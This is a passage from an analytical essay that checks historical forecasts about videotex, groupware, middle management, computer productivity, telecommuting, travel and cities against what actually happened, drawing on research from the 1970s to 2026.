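In most companies, the managers who want to launch a product are the ones who order the forecast. A manager who shows the board an honest estimate, say a 15 percent chance of success, seems to lack confidence, especially if rival projects come with optimistic forecasts. Carey and Elton, who both worked as consultants to communications companies, say they know of several cases in which a sponsor suppressed a study because its forecast was too low. They don't name the sponsors, so nobody can check these cases, but managers clearly have a reason to suppress low forecasts.

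Research firms that sold the same report to many buyers had a different reason to forecast high adoption. A startling number got the firm into the newspapers and brought in new clients. Analysts faced little penalty for being wrong, because by the target year they had often changed jobs and few people remembered who had predicted what. Officials sometimes asked for forecasts that nobody could honestly supply. In the late 1980s, one US federal agency wanted to know how widely households would be using every present and future information service in 25 years, broken down by race and income.

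Bias can't be the whole explanation, since McKinsey was working for a company that stood to gain from a high number. The methods were also weak. Many forecasters asked people whether they would buy something they had never seen. A telephone interviewer describes the product's good points, and the respondent hasn't had a chance to discover the bad ones. Some people asked about high-definition television thought the question was whether they would like a new set with a good picture, and said yes. In the early 1980s a group of companies paid for a study that showed audiences a simulated home banking and shopping service in a theatre. Most people appeared ready to subscribe. Several large corporations launched such services on the strength of the results, but the public took very little interest. Elton wrote of demand predictions based on surveys of potential users that there is "no evidence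 to suggest that these have any value at all".

Trials in real homes give better evidence, but people use a new service more in the first weeks than they do later. The French users who stopped within two months would have counted as enthusiasts in a six-week trial. And as Weinstein pointed out, customers who pay nothing show only that they like the service when it is free.

Instead of asking people, some forecasters assumed that a new service would take a share of an existing market. They started with a large, well-measured total, such as American spending on cable television and video rentals, and assumed the service would capture 10 percent. This method could turn a cautious-sounding share into a large forecast, since 10 percent of a $40 billion market is $4 billion, and nothing in the method ruled out a share of zero.

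Expert panels were a flawed way to forecast adoption too, because the people who know most about a new technology have often staked their careers on it. In the 1970s, nobody could have had much experience with videotex in the home, either. J. Scott Armstrong, a specialist in forecasting methods, reviewed many studies and concluded that expertise in a subject, beyond a minimal level, hardly improves forecasts of change, so he advised hiring the cheapest expert.

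Unstated assumptions harmed forecasts at least as much. Some providers of early online services saw that businesses would pay $100 an hour for information and reasoned that the public would consider $20 an hour a bargain. But the businesses had a specific and valuable need for the information that most families lacked. In 1998 Wall Street analysts forecast 30 million satellite telephone users by 2006. They assumed, probably without writing it down, that ordinary mobile networks would stay patchy. By the time the Iridium satellites were ready, most of the expected customers had an ordinary mobile phone.

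Simpler products already on sale often beat more glamorous ones. In the late 1970s, technical experts expected electronic mail to outdo the fax machine easily, since sending text as characters takes far less capacity than sending a picture of the page. Offices bought fax machines instead, which required little training and had fewer problems with incompatible standards. As late as 1991, ordinary conference calls still brought in much more money than video conferencing. Videotex companies worried about one another and about whose graphics standard would win, while text-only services for personal computers took their customers.

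Baer noticed in the mid-1980s that products that work on their own, such as video recorders, spread within a few years, while anything that needs a network may take a decade or more. The maker of a video recorder only has to persuade the buyer, but a network must also work with other people's equipment and satisfy regulators. In 1983 only about 400,000 American homes had a computer with a modem, which connects it to a telephone line. This publicly available figure limited what any forecast of home networking could plausibly predict.

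### The short run and the long run

According to a popular saying, people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Many people credit it to Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future when the Tydeman team wrote its report. The table arranges the main forecasts by time horizon.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
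| LINK Resources, 1983: American homes with direct satellite television, 1985 | 2 | 1.8 million | None |
| LINK Resources, 1988: American homes with a modem, 1992 | 4 | 23.9 percent | 11 percent in 1994 |
| Six forecasts: American homes with videotex, 1990 | About 5 to 8 | Median about 9 million | About 1 million |
| A consulting group, 1995: American homes with "screen phones" for getting online, 2005 | 10 | 50 to 60 percent | None |
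| Videotex Industry Association, 1988: North Americans using videotex, 2000 | 12 | 50 percent | About 44 percent of Americans used the Internet |
| AT&T, 1960s: Picturephones in use, 1980 | More than 10 | 1 million | Almost none |
| Tydeman and colleagues, 1982: American homes with two-way videotex, 2000 | 18 | 40 percent | 41.5 percent had the Internet |
| McKinsey, early 1980s: mobile phone users worldwide, 2000 | Nearly 20 | 900,000 | About 740 million |

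The short-run half of the saying holds up well. Every forecast that looked less than ten years ahead was too high, and Carey and Elton judged that most forecasts of new media were also too high. But they were writing about forecasting errors and surely left out some accurate forecasts.

The half about the long run fits the forecasts poorly. Of the five that looked ten years or more ahead, only McKinsey's was too low. AT&T's and the consulting group's were far too high. The other two were close if the Internet counts as videotex, though the Videotex Industry Association called its number a "vision", which is closer to a goal than a forecast. Five cases can't settle the matter, but they give no reason to raise every long-range forecast.

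The saying sounds truer than this because people usually apply it to technologies that succeeded, not to failures like the screen phone. Even good forecasters should look too pessimistic about the successes, as Carey and Elton's example shows. The forecaster who allowed for failure and said 80 was doing the job properly, but would still look too pessimistic if the technology succeeded.

It's also hard to use the saying in advance, because it doesn't specify when the short run ends. For home networks in the United States it ended around 1995, when the Web took off, but for Picturephones it still hadn't ended by 2000. McKinsey's forecast for 2000 fits the saying, but knowing the saying would have helped McKinsey little, because the error began with its assumptions about what a mobile phone was for.

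## Claims about groupware and organizations

Groupware vendors had less trouble getting their software installed than videotex companies had selling terminals to households, because calendars and messaging tools often came with office systems that companies were buying anyway. But employees then ignored much of this software. *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (Palen and Grudin, 2003) therefore distinguishes deployment, when a company makes software available, from adoption, when individual employees start using it.

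### The office of 1985

Forecasts of the electronic office came before most of the software. The Stanford Research Institute's 1976 report "Office of the Future" predicted that the manager of 1985 would have no personal secretary and would dictate memos to a central pool of female "word processing specialists", according to Infostory's *The Future is Not What it Used to Be*. The report correctly predicted that computing power that had cost $1 million in 1955 would cost under $1,000 by 1985 and fit in a briefcase. But it still had the manager using a terminal on a central system, and it didn't predict that managers would type, which was low-status work until the personal computer made it fashionable.

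From the late 1970s, minicomputer makers sold "office automation", which they said would support whole groups. Shared calendars were supposed to find meeting times automatically, and co-authoring programs to track drafts and comments. Electronic meeting rooms were supposed to help participants reach better decisions by having them type ideas and votes into linked computers. By 1990 the results were so poor that Robert Kraut, a researcher on a conference panel, called email the only success. Grudin and Poltrock, in *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Groupware*, blame the failure of office automation more on ignorance of how groups work than on technical problems.

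### The meeting scheduler

Many office systems of the 1980s included an automatic meeting scheduler. A manager entered the names of the people who should attend, and the program searched their calendars for an hour when everyone was free. Hardly anyone used the feature, even in the companies that developed it.

Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, explained this with interviews and data that Susan Ehrlich had gathered on early electronic calendars. Managers had electronic calendars because their secretaries kept them up to date. Only about one in four employees who managed no staff kept one, since a paper calendar was easier to carry into a meeting. The program treated an empty calendar as a free week and booked meetings on top of real appointments. If one engineer in four keeps a calendar and a manager invites five at random, the chance that all five keep one is 0.25⁵, or about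 one in a thousand. Even if three in four kept one, the chance would be only 24 percent.

The scheduler didn't work well among managers either, because they often weren't available at times that looked free. Ehrlich found that managers might reject the whole system if someone else booked their open time.

The deeper problem was that the people who did the extra work weren't the ones who benefited. Suppose seven engineers each spend 20 minutes a week keeping a calendar so that a scheduler can save their manager two hours. The group spends 140 minutes to save 120. If the manager saves four hours instead, the group gains 100 minutes, but each engineer is still 20 minutes worse off. A company might order its staff to do extra work for an expensive payroll system, but it wouldn't do so for a minor feature of its office software.

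### Grudin's eight challenges

Grudin, in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, extended the argument in 1994 to eight challenges for developers.

1. The people who do the work may not be the ones who benefit. Programs that attached voice comments to documents had the same fault as the scheduler. Speaking is faster than typing, but the listener can't skim a recording and has to type in any changes.
2. Groupware needs a critical mass of users. People may also prefer to consult a shared database that others keep up to date, and if everyone does that, the database is useless. One company's voice-mail system caught on only after top management removed the receptionists who took messages.
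3. Software can offend against unwritten social rules. A scheduler that ranked meetings by priority failed because people didn't want to tell colleagues publicly that their meeting mattered little. Another system asked any employee who reported a problem to send progress reports to the chief executive, so employees stopped reporting problems.
4. Real work is full of exceptions. Sales staff at a chocolate factory let a customer change a Friday order until Monday afternoon, which the new order system couldn't handle. Head office spent enough money to make the system work, but few groupware products have that kind of backing.
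5. People use group features only occasionally. Most writing is solitary, even on a joint paper, and few writers will give up a favourite word processor for one that supports co-authors.
6. Groupware is hard to test. An hour in a laboratory shows a lot about how one person uses a drawing program, but a group's habits develop over weeks. More than ten members of a research laboratory tested a co-authoring program there, and months later nobody used it outside the tests.
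7. Intuition misleads the managers who choose what to develop. They call meetings themselves, so they see the scheduler's benefits and overlook the work it makes for others.
8. Groupware needs a careful introduction. A word processor that one customer in five likes can make a fortune. A program for teams of five nurses that only one nurse in each team likes is a disaster.

The examples came from developers' experience and published case studies, and nobody had counted how often each problem made a product fail. A list of eight ways to fail can explain nearly any failure afterwards, so it is more convincing if it can also explain a success.

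### Why email escaped

Email passes this test fairly well. The person with something to say does the typing, and the recipient reads it when convenient. Email is useful with only one correspondent, so early users didn't have to wait for the whole office to adopt it. People could write as they would in a letter or conversation, without following a set procedure. Email spread mostly from universities and public networks. Some managers disliked it because staff could write directly to each other or to the boss's boss, but enough people wanted it that their objections rarely mattered.

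Work is evenly balanced between writer and reader when a message goes to one person. But if someone spends five minutes on a message to 500 colleagues and each takes a minute to read it, the readers together spend more than eight hours. Grudin had already listed junk email among the side effects in 1994.

### Calendars ten years later

In 1988 Grudin asked whether a groupware product could succeed if individuals were free to decide whether to do the extra work it required, and answered, "Unfortunately, probably not." Shared calendars proved this forecast wrong within a decade. In the mid-1990s Palen and Grudin studied Microsoft and Sun Microsystems with 17 interviews and a survey sent to about 3,000 people at each company. They estimated that at least 75 percent of employees used the shared calendar, although top management had not required it.

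Every employee at the two companies now had a computer on one company-wide network, and the calendar was tied to email, so people who didn't use it kept receiving invitations from people who did. Calendars had also become useful to the people who kept one. At Microsoft, 93 percent of developers considered automatic reminders important, compared with 60 percent of administrative assistants. Once enough people had joined, they pressed their colleagues to do the same, and one Sun employee admitted to pressing managers "considerably".

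Grudin was wrong that individual choice wouldn't be enough, but right about the remedy. The 1988 paper recommended giving every user a direct benefit and adding room booking, and 57 percent of Microsoft respondents named room booking as a reason for joining. Both companies used calendar software they had developed, which made them unusually favourable settings for adoption. But early calendars had failed in similar engineering companies, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

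The promoters of the 1980s were right about shared calendars, though about ten years early. They were wrong about automatic scheduling, because employees at Microsoft and Sun mostly checked each other's calendars and picked a time themselves, using the automatic feature only for very large meetings. Shared documents spread when Microsoft and others built comments, version tracking and joint editing into ordinary word processors, much as Grudin had advised in 1994. Specially equipped electronic meeting rooms stayed rare.

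### Two companies in 2023

For *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, the Danish researchers Duckert and Bjørn observed office work for 130 hours at a company that ran computer systems for banks and at an entertainment group. Some people at both companies worked at home for part of the week. By then, groupware was as ordinary as the telephone. The table shows what had become of each challenge.

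| Grudin's challenge | What Duckert and Bjørn saw |
|---|---|
| Work and benefit | Four people in a meeting room struggled with sound faults so that two colleagues could join from home. The project manager later set aside 15 minutes before each meeting to test the equipment. |
| Critical mass | Everyone used the software, but consultants sent staff pictures of a schedule they couldn't open, and two teams planned the same job for different dates. |
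| Social rules | Two people in the office got their manager to reorganize the team's shared folders, and colleagues elsewhere heard about it afterwards. |
| Exceptions | Little trouble. Staff adapted Microsoft Teams to teaching, planning and social events. |
| Rarely used features | The opposite problem. Group tools were always open, and people struggled to keep their tasks separate. |
| Testing | Harder than before, because a team might share a room one day and be scattered the next. |
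| Managers' intuition | One company bought an 85-inch screen on wheels that nobody used during the fieldwork. |
| Introduction | Staff called a new internal social network "yet another platform", since Teams already did the same things. |

Duckert and Bjørn conclude that six of the challenges persist with new complications, and they reworded the ones about exceptions and rarely used features. This may overstate how well Grudin's list held up, because they sorted their notes under his eight headings and so were likely to find something for each. For example, under critical mass, the staff they observed lacked permission to open a file, whereas Grudin's engineers had permission but no reason to use it. In these two companies, getting people to use groupware at all was largely no longer a problem. The disparity between work and benefit remained, as the people in the meeting room did all the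 work for colleagues at home.

Software companies are now adding AI to the same programs, and it may shift work between people in similar ways. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a field experiment with Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams, suggests that automatic summaries could make meetings more effective. Workers might then hold more meetings or clear their schedules. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), about small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, draws on earlier research to argue that generative AI can make a first draft easier to produce but add the work of checking it and tracing its sources. If one employee generates the draft and another has to check it, the benefit and the extra work go to different people, as in Grudin's first challenge.

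### Would computers centralize control?

Grudin expected email to weaken authority by letting people go around their managers. In "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, the business professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler had predicted that information technology would strengthen authority by letting top managers take back decisions they had delegated. They also expected many middle managers' jobs to become routine and a few to move up.

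Companies were then hiring middle managers in large numbers and continued to do so. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalled experts who had said that middle management would disappear by 1980, and commented that few predictions had been disproved "so fast and so completely". By 1970 the experts also disagreed about the direction of change. *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel, 1970) found a "full spectrum of arguments" about what computers would do to organizations.

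Drucker made a similar forecast in 1988, writing that within twenty years the typical large business would have no more than a third as many managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, cite this as a fall of over 60 percent in ten years, half the time he gave. Large American companies did remove layers of management in the 1990s. But the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini, using government employment data, found that the number of American managers, supervisors and administrators more than doubled between 1983 and the mid-2010s, while other jobs grew by less than half. Their count covers employers of every size, so it doesn't exactly test a forecast about large businesses, but it makes a fall of two-thirds very unlikely.

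Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed three decades of studies and found evidence that computers reduce the number of middle managers and evidence that they increase it. Whisler interviewed staff at 19 insurance companies and found that computers removed levels of management. At a shoe manufacturer, another researcher found that new systems cut clerical staff by 17 percent and raised the number of managers by more than 22 percent. In a study of computer conferencing at a company that was merging two divisions, the number of middle managers in the line of command fell, the number of specialists higher up rose, and total staff stayed the same. Few of the studies defined "middle manager", which may explain some of the conflicting results.

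Pinsonneault and Kraemer's main explanation was that the effect depends on who makes the decisions. Top managers who control both the computers and the organization tend to use the technology to cut middle managers, while middle managers who control both use it to add to their own numbers. Their later study, *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), supported this pattern with data from city governments.

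The type of technology also matters. In 2014 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported on about a thousand manufacturing firms in America and Europe. Plants made more of their own decisions where systems gave their managers better information, and fewer where internal networks made it easier to ask headquarters. Leavitt and Whisler's forecast was right for some companies and systems, but they had presented it as the general trend. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* calls their analysis broadly true, though not for all the reasons they gave, and notes that they offered no empirical evidence.

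### The productivity paradox

If computers improved organizations, workers should have produced more per hour. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, although companies were spending heavily on computers.

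Part of the explanation was that computers were less common than they looked, making up only about 2 percent of American business equipment and buildings in the early 1990s. Economists usually estimate how much a type of equipment adds to growth by multiplying its share of income by the growth rate of its quantity. If computers earned 1 percent of income and their quantity grew by 20 percent a year, they added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Other influences could easily hide an effect that small.

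Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, offered another explanation in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of American factory machinery. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work and build cheaper single-storey factories. Owners often waited to do this until their old factories wore out. Electricity did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose very fast during the 1920s.

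David argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same thing about electricity as Solow said about computers. The comparison implied that computers would raise productivity once companies had reorganized around them. Productivity growth did pick up, to nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found evidence that reorganization mattered in data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The measured benefit of computers was up to five times larger over five to seven years than over one year, and they attributed the difference to changes in how the firms worked.

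David's claim was therefore right about the direction and probably about the mechanism, but the timing fits less well. If 1990 corresponded to 1900, the fast growth should have come around 2010 and lasted about a decade. Instead it was over by 2005, and productivity grew only about 1.5 percent a year from then until 2019. The strict rule doesn't count this against David because he gave no date for computers. But a claim of delay with no date is very hard to refute, because slow growth can always be taken to mean that the payoff is still to come. Economists have since made this argument about AI.

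In 2000, the economist Robert Gordon argued that computers and the Internet didn't measure up to electricity and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth century. His argument looked wrong for the next four years, as growth stayed high and spread to retailing and other services, but it has looked much better since.

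## Claims about distance, including work at home, travel and cities

Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to change who made the decisions in an office. Other forecasters expected networks to let office workers stay at home, because they could communicate without being there in person. They reasoned that these workers would drive less and that companies that met remotely would fly fewer people to meetings, so the country would burn less fuel. People would also no longer have to pay to live in a city to be near an office.

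### From Nilles to Cairncross

Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in the 1970s. According to Belson, he calculated that 48.3 percent of American workers in 1970 handled information and were therefore candidates for telecommuting. His team also studied 2,048 employees of an insurance company in Los Angeles, who commuted an average of 21.4 miles a day, counting both directions. Their driving cost $2.73 million a year at 1974 prices. Nilles modelled small offices near where they lived rather than assuming that they would work at home.

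In *The Third Wave*, a bestseller about the society that would follow industrialism, Toffler (1980) described work moving into the home, which he called the "electronic cottage". He quoted a manager at a Western Electric factory who said 600 to 700 of 2,000 staff could do their jobs at home, and a Canadian drug company's vice-president who said 75 percent of 300 could. Toffler wouldn't say whether this would become normal, but he wrote that if as few as 10 to 20 percent of workers began working at home over the next 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities, families and politics would change "almost beyond our recognition".

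Hiltz and Turoff's 1978 list included working at home for at least half the week. One consultant Toffler quoted expected word-processing centres in people's homes by the mid-1980s, and another expected working at home to be widespread by the 1990s.

The argument's best-known slogan comes from the journalist Frances Cairncross's *The Death of Distance* (1997), which forecast that distance would no longer determine the cost of communicating and that location would matter much less to business. Many people now use her title as shorthand for the end of cities, though she expected cities to survive as centres of culture and entertainment. The technology writer George Gilder had gone further in 1995, calling big cities leftover baggage from the industrial era.

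### Who could work at home, and who did

The forecasters were right about how many people could work at home. By the 1990 census more than 58 percent of American employees had information jobs, as Nilles had predicted. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, close to the Western Electric manager's figure.

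Telework grew less than forecast. In 1981 Nilles forecast 10 million American teleworkers by 1990, but Belson found only 7 million for 1994. Even that figure overstates the change, because most teleworkers still went to the office on most days. Mokhtarian (1996), in *The information highway*, estimated that 6 percent of California's workers telecommuted in 1991, for an average of 1.2 days a week. That is about 1.4 percent of workdays (0.06 × 1.2 ÷ 5).

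Counting days is therefore the better test. The table gives full days worked at home as a share of all paid workdays in the United States. The figures up to 2023 come from Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, and the latest from Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*.

| Date | Share of paid workdays at home |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Under 0.5 percent |
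| Mid-1990s | About 3 percent |
| 2019 | About 7 percent |
| Peak in 2020 | 61.5 percent |
| June 2023 | 28 percent |
| July 2026 | About 26 percent |

The later figures come mainly from a monthly online survey, which misses people who never go online. Other surveys give very different estimates, but Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Work from Home* that most of the disagreement disappears when the surveys define home working the same way and cover the same workers. Their preferred estimate for 2025 was a quarter of workdays. The monthly figures also fluctuate, falling from 27.3 percent in December 2025 to 24.5 percent in January 2026 (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026, *Work from Home Rate*), so a change of one or two points means little.

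In the year to August 2026, 12 percent of full-time employees worked entirely at home and 26 percent split the week between home and the office. Most of those who split it seem to work at home slightly less than Hiltz and Turoff's half, since they typically spend three days in the office and two at home. The share working at home had not reached Toffler's 10 to 20 percent by 2010, the end of his 30 years, but it did after 2020, and American life has changed since then, though not beyond recognition.

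Toffler was partly right about who would work from home. He thought that people who typed, entered data or prepared invoices could do so most easily because they needed few meetings. Fully remote workers do tend to have jobs like payroll processing and telephone support, but graduates work at home more overall. In 2026 people with graduate degrees worked about 33 percent of their days at home, compared with 19 percent for people with no more than a high school education.

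### Why the early estimates were so high

Transport planners hoped telecommuting would relieve traffic, so they commissioned forecasts of how many miles of driving it would save. Tal, in *Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy*, compared thirteen of these, published from 1969 to the early 2000s, and found that the predicted savings shrank as time went on. (TDM is travel demand management, which means changing how people travel instead of building more roads.)

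The National Academy of Engineering's 1969 forecast multiplied an unpublished 1955 figure for work trips by a guess at the share that telecommunications could replace. One version of the guess was labelled "extreme optimism" and another was half as large. Forecasters in 1977 and 1978 reused these factors. One of them warned that the result was "Not so much forecast as a statement of potential", but later writers often ignored the warning. Forecasters began only in the late 1980s to estimate how many of the people who could telecommute would want to, how many would do so, and how often.

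Tal's trend depends partly on which forecasts are included. The year of publication explains 39 percent of the variation among all thirteen forecasts, but 62 percent without the 1969 forecast, which Tal considered too old. Tal had no reliable figures for actual savings, so the comparison shows that forecasters became more cautious but not whether they became accurate.

Sceptics were at a disadvantage because they had no numbers. A researcher who wrote in 1970 that cities "must look elsewhere" to solve their congestion was right, but couldn't say how small the effect of telecommunications would be. Officials who wanted a number for a plan had only the optimists' forecasts. Salomon (1998), in *Technological change and social forecasting*, also blamed the appeal of the idea and the interests of its promoters.

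Careless citation also helped unsupported figures spread. Mokhtarian describes how Salomon traced the sources of a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12 percent of all trips. Of the three sources it cited, one contained no such forecast, and another cited three further studies, at least one of which also lacked the figure. Salomon also couldn't find the origin of a claim that telecommuting raised productivity by 200 percent. Mokhtarian suggests that someone lost the decimal point in 20.0.

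### Right outcome, wrong cause

Toffler wrote that big office towers might stand half empty within his readers' lifetimes. Kastle Systems, which runs the entry systems of many American offices, found that office attendance in ten large cities in 2025 was a little over half its pre-pandemic level. Under the lenient rule, his forecast looks like a remarkable hit.

Toffler expected work to move home mainly because telecommunications was getting cheaper and commuting more expensive. He wrote, "At some point the curves must cross." They crossed well before 2020. In 2005, driving the Los Angeles insurance workers' 21.4 miles a day cost about $2,100 a year at the US tax authorities' mileage rate, while a home broadband connection cost around $500. Home working still grew slowly for another fifteen years. One likely reason is that employees paid for most of the commute while employers decided where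 the work took place, the same mismatch of costs and benefits that Grudin found in groupware. Belson, citing other researchers, reported that managers felt uneasy about staff they couldn't see.

Then governments told people to stay at home. The revised version of Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, estimates that this forced experiment accounts for over 90 percent of the rise in home working since 2019. A single company had found it hard to learn how well home working could go while its customers and suppliers were still in their offices, but in 2020 they all tried it at once. Most American workers found that they got more done at home than they had expected, and employers planned more home days for the workers whose productivity at home had most exceeded their expectations.

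Many employers had in effect forecast that people would work badly at home. This was too pessimistic, as *The Big Shift in Working Arrangements* (2025) says of opinion before the pandemic. The revised paper's economic model implies that going back to the old arrangements would cut output per hour by 3.5 percent, counting commuting time as work. The loss would presumably be smaller if commuting time were left out.

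Toffler and Nilles still deserve some credit, because cheap communication was necessary for the shift to working at home, though it wasn't enough. Zoom, Dropbox and Slack didn't exist in 2000, when almost no American home had broadband. By 2018 more than 70 percent of adults had it. If a pandemic had closed offices in 1990, staff would have gone home with telephones and floppy disks, and most would probably have gone back when they could. Toffler also expected gasoline shortages and rationing to disrupt commuting and push people towards working at home, which is the closest any of these forecasters came to describing what happened in the pandemic.

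The pandemic also makes the forecasts look less late than they were. It raised home working by the equivalent of almost 40 years of growth at the earlier rate. On the old trend, home working would have reached its present level in the late 2050s, and Hiltz and Turoff would have been about 60 years late instead of 25. This is a rough estimate, because the trend might have steepened without the pandemic. A property investor who sold every office tower after reading Toffler in 1980 would have had to wait forty years to be right.

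A forecast that got the outcome right but the cause wrong therefore counts for less than one that got both right. The forecasters understood what the technology would allow and why people would like it, but they misjudged what was holding it back. Someone who used the same reasoning to forecast another change would probably get the timing wrong, and might be wrong about whether the change would happen at all.

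A 2021 forecast was based on a better understanding of the cause. The original version of *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, by Barrero and colleagues, predicted that Americans would work 20 percent of full workdays at home after the pandemic, and the figure settled at about 25 percent. The prediction came from surveys of 30,000 people who had just spent months working at home or watching colleagues do it. Elton's claim that surveys are worthless for predicting demand was about people who had never used the product.

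### Calls, trips and fuel

In 1984 Hiltz distinguished between substitution, add-on and expansion in the telephone calls of EIES users. The same distinction helps to explain why working from home reduced travel so little. Substitution was most common among heavy users, whom Hiltz thought the best guide to what would happen if such systems spread.

Four-fifths of her respondents saw no effect on how many professional meetings they attended, and the rest were as likely to go to more as to fewer. Almost a quarter of the heaviest users travelled more to visit distant colleagues. A typed message can replace a telephone call because it does much the same job, but it is a poor replacement for a visit, and people also make new friends to visit through messages.

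Companies that sold video conferencing expected it to replace business trips, so their forecasters counted existing meetings. Elton pointed out in 1991 that much of its value lay in meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without a key person, or not at all. Video conferencing did not replace a trip in those cases. Dutton wrote in *Telecommunication-Transportation Tradeoffs Revisited* (2008) that most studies had failed to find telecommunications replacing travel, and that the two often rose together. During the pandemic, video meetings do seem to have replaced some trips. The Global Business Travel Association put worldwide spending on business travel in 2024 at about $1.5 trillion, slightly above the 2019 level but well below it after adjusting for inflation.

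Commuting ought to be the easiest kind of travel for networks to replace, because a person who works at home all day doesn't make the trip. Mokhtarian and two colleagues reviewed trials in which telecommuters drove about 53 miles on an ordinary weekday and 13 on a day at home, a saving of 75 percent. Across California in 1991, the savings came to half of one percent of the miles people drove, because few people telecommuted and those who did worked at home about one day in four. Telecommuters also lived twice as far from work as other people, so a typical worker would save less. Mokhtarian calculated that even if 25 to 35 percent of workers telecommuted, with everything else unchanged, the state would save only 2 to 3 percent of its transport fuel. She warned that other drivers would fill the emptier roads.

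Home working has since gone well past her generous case. In California, 1.4 percent of workdays at home went with a 0.5 percent saving in miles. At that ratio, the 19-point rise in the share of workdays at home since 2019 should have cut national driving by nearly 7 percent, or perhaps half that if the new home workers live closer to their offices. But Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, much the same as in 2019, which means driving per person fell by perhaps 2 to 3 percent as the population grew. Mokhtarian was close on the total saving but underestimated the amount of home working, so each day at home saved even less than her sceptical estimate implied.

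The fuel claims of the 1970s were much larger. Toffler reported a calculation by Nilles that replacing 12 to 14 percent of urban commuting in 1975 would have saved about 75 million barrels of gasoline and ended the need to import gasoline. That may have been roughly true, but the United States imported most of its foreign oil as crude, and 75 million barrels was about 3 percent of the 2.2 billion barrels of oil and oil products it imported that year. The calculation also left out extra trips that people might make because they were at home.

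### Cities

The claims about travel and cities partly contradict each other. If people telecommute so that they can live deep in the countryside, they will drive further whenever they do go to work. Mokhtarian noticed this in 1996. Part-time home working makes the problem worse. Someone who commutes half an hour each way, five days a week, can move fifty minutes away, go in three days a week, and still travel five hours a week.

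The economists Gaspar and Glaeser, in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (1998), explained why better telecommunications might help cities. They treated a city as a way of making face-to-face meetings easier. Telecommunications replaces some meetings, which weakens cities, but it also lets people keep up more relationships, many of which lead to meetings. Suppose a lawyer visits each of 20 contacts twice a year, for a total of 40 visits, and e-mail then halves the visits each contact needs. The lawyer would make 20 visits a year with the same number of contacts, but 50 if e-mail made it possible to keep up with 50 contacts. Evidence is needed to show which effect is larger. Gaspar and Glaeser concluded that telecommunications might strengthen cities, or at least was not a strong substitute for them.

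The telephone is one precedent. According to the Manhattan Institute, some experts first expected it to solve the problems of country life, but by 1906 one could call it "the greatest urbanizer on record". As late as the 1970s, more than three-quarters of calls went to someone less than six miles away. In 1997 e-mail was most common in the largest cities, even after allowing for education, according to the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology*. The e-mail finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because new technology often reaches big cities first, whatever its later effects.

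Better communication did hurt some cities, by making it easier to move factories elsewhere. Glaeser and Ponzetto report in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* that of the twenty American cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle had lost population by 1980. The main cause was manufacturing, as executives who stayed in the old cities could now run plants in cheaper places. After 1980, New York grew from 7.1 million people to 8.8 million in 2020, while Detroit shrank from 1.2 million to about 640,000. Over the same period, Americans went from having almost no home computers to having the Internet in nearly every home. New York's economy relied on finance, law and media, which depend on information that networks can carry, so Gilder's argument should have applied more to New York than to Detroit.

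The pandemic was a harder test of the claim. New York had about 8.5 million people in mid-2024, about 4 percent fewer than in 2020, and many people left the centres of big cities for their suburbs. But most American home workers still go to an office on some days and have to live within reach of it. Barrero and colleagues found in 2023 that home working was least common in sparsely populated places, where Toffler's cottages might have been expected, and that elsewhere it rose strongly with population density. Mokhtarian had predicted continued growth in metropolitan areas, several centres within each, and some movement to the country. She called this "evolution, not revolution", and her forecast has been much more accurate than Gilder's.

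## Claims about friendship, community and politics

Gaspar and Glaeser argued that e-mail would let people keep up more relationships, and were mainly interested in its effect on cities. Other writers asked how networks would affect friendship, neighbourhoods and government. Optimists expected networks to introduce people who could never have met otherwise, while pessimists expected people to sit alone at a screen and lose touch with their existing friends.

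### Hopes and fears about friendship

Lee Sproull and Sara Kiesler, who studied electronic mail in large organizations, made a careful case for optimism in *Connections* (1991). They thought planners usually predicted how much time and money a technology would save but missed how it would change whom people notice, talk to and depend on. Sproull, quoted by Belson, wrote that the telephone had "extensive and unanticipated effects", partly because it put people in regular contact with others who weren't nearby. She and Kiesler had seen e-mail begin to do the same in offices, and thought that staff on the edge of an organization had the most to gain.

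Howard Rheingold's *The Virtual Community* (1993) made the case for virtual communities to the general public. Rheingold had spent years on the WELL, a Californian conferencing system, and described how its members supported a father whose son had leukaemia. He defined a virtual community as a group that forms when people talk in public for long enough, and with enough feeling, to build personal relationships. He also warned, in a *Newsweek* article excerpted by Elon University that contains his conditional forecast of electronic democracy, that virtual communities "are not utopias" and that swindlers would exploit the gap between a person and an online persona.

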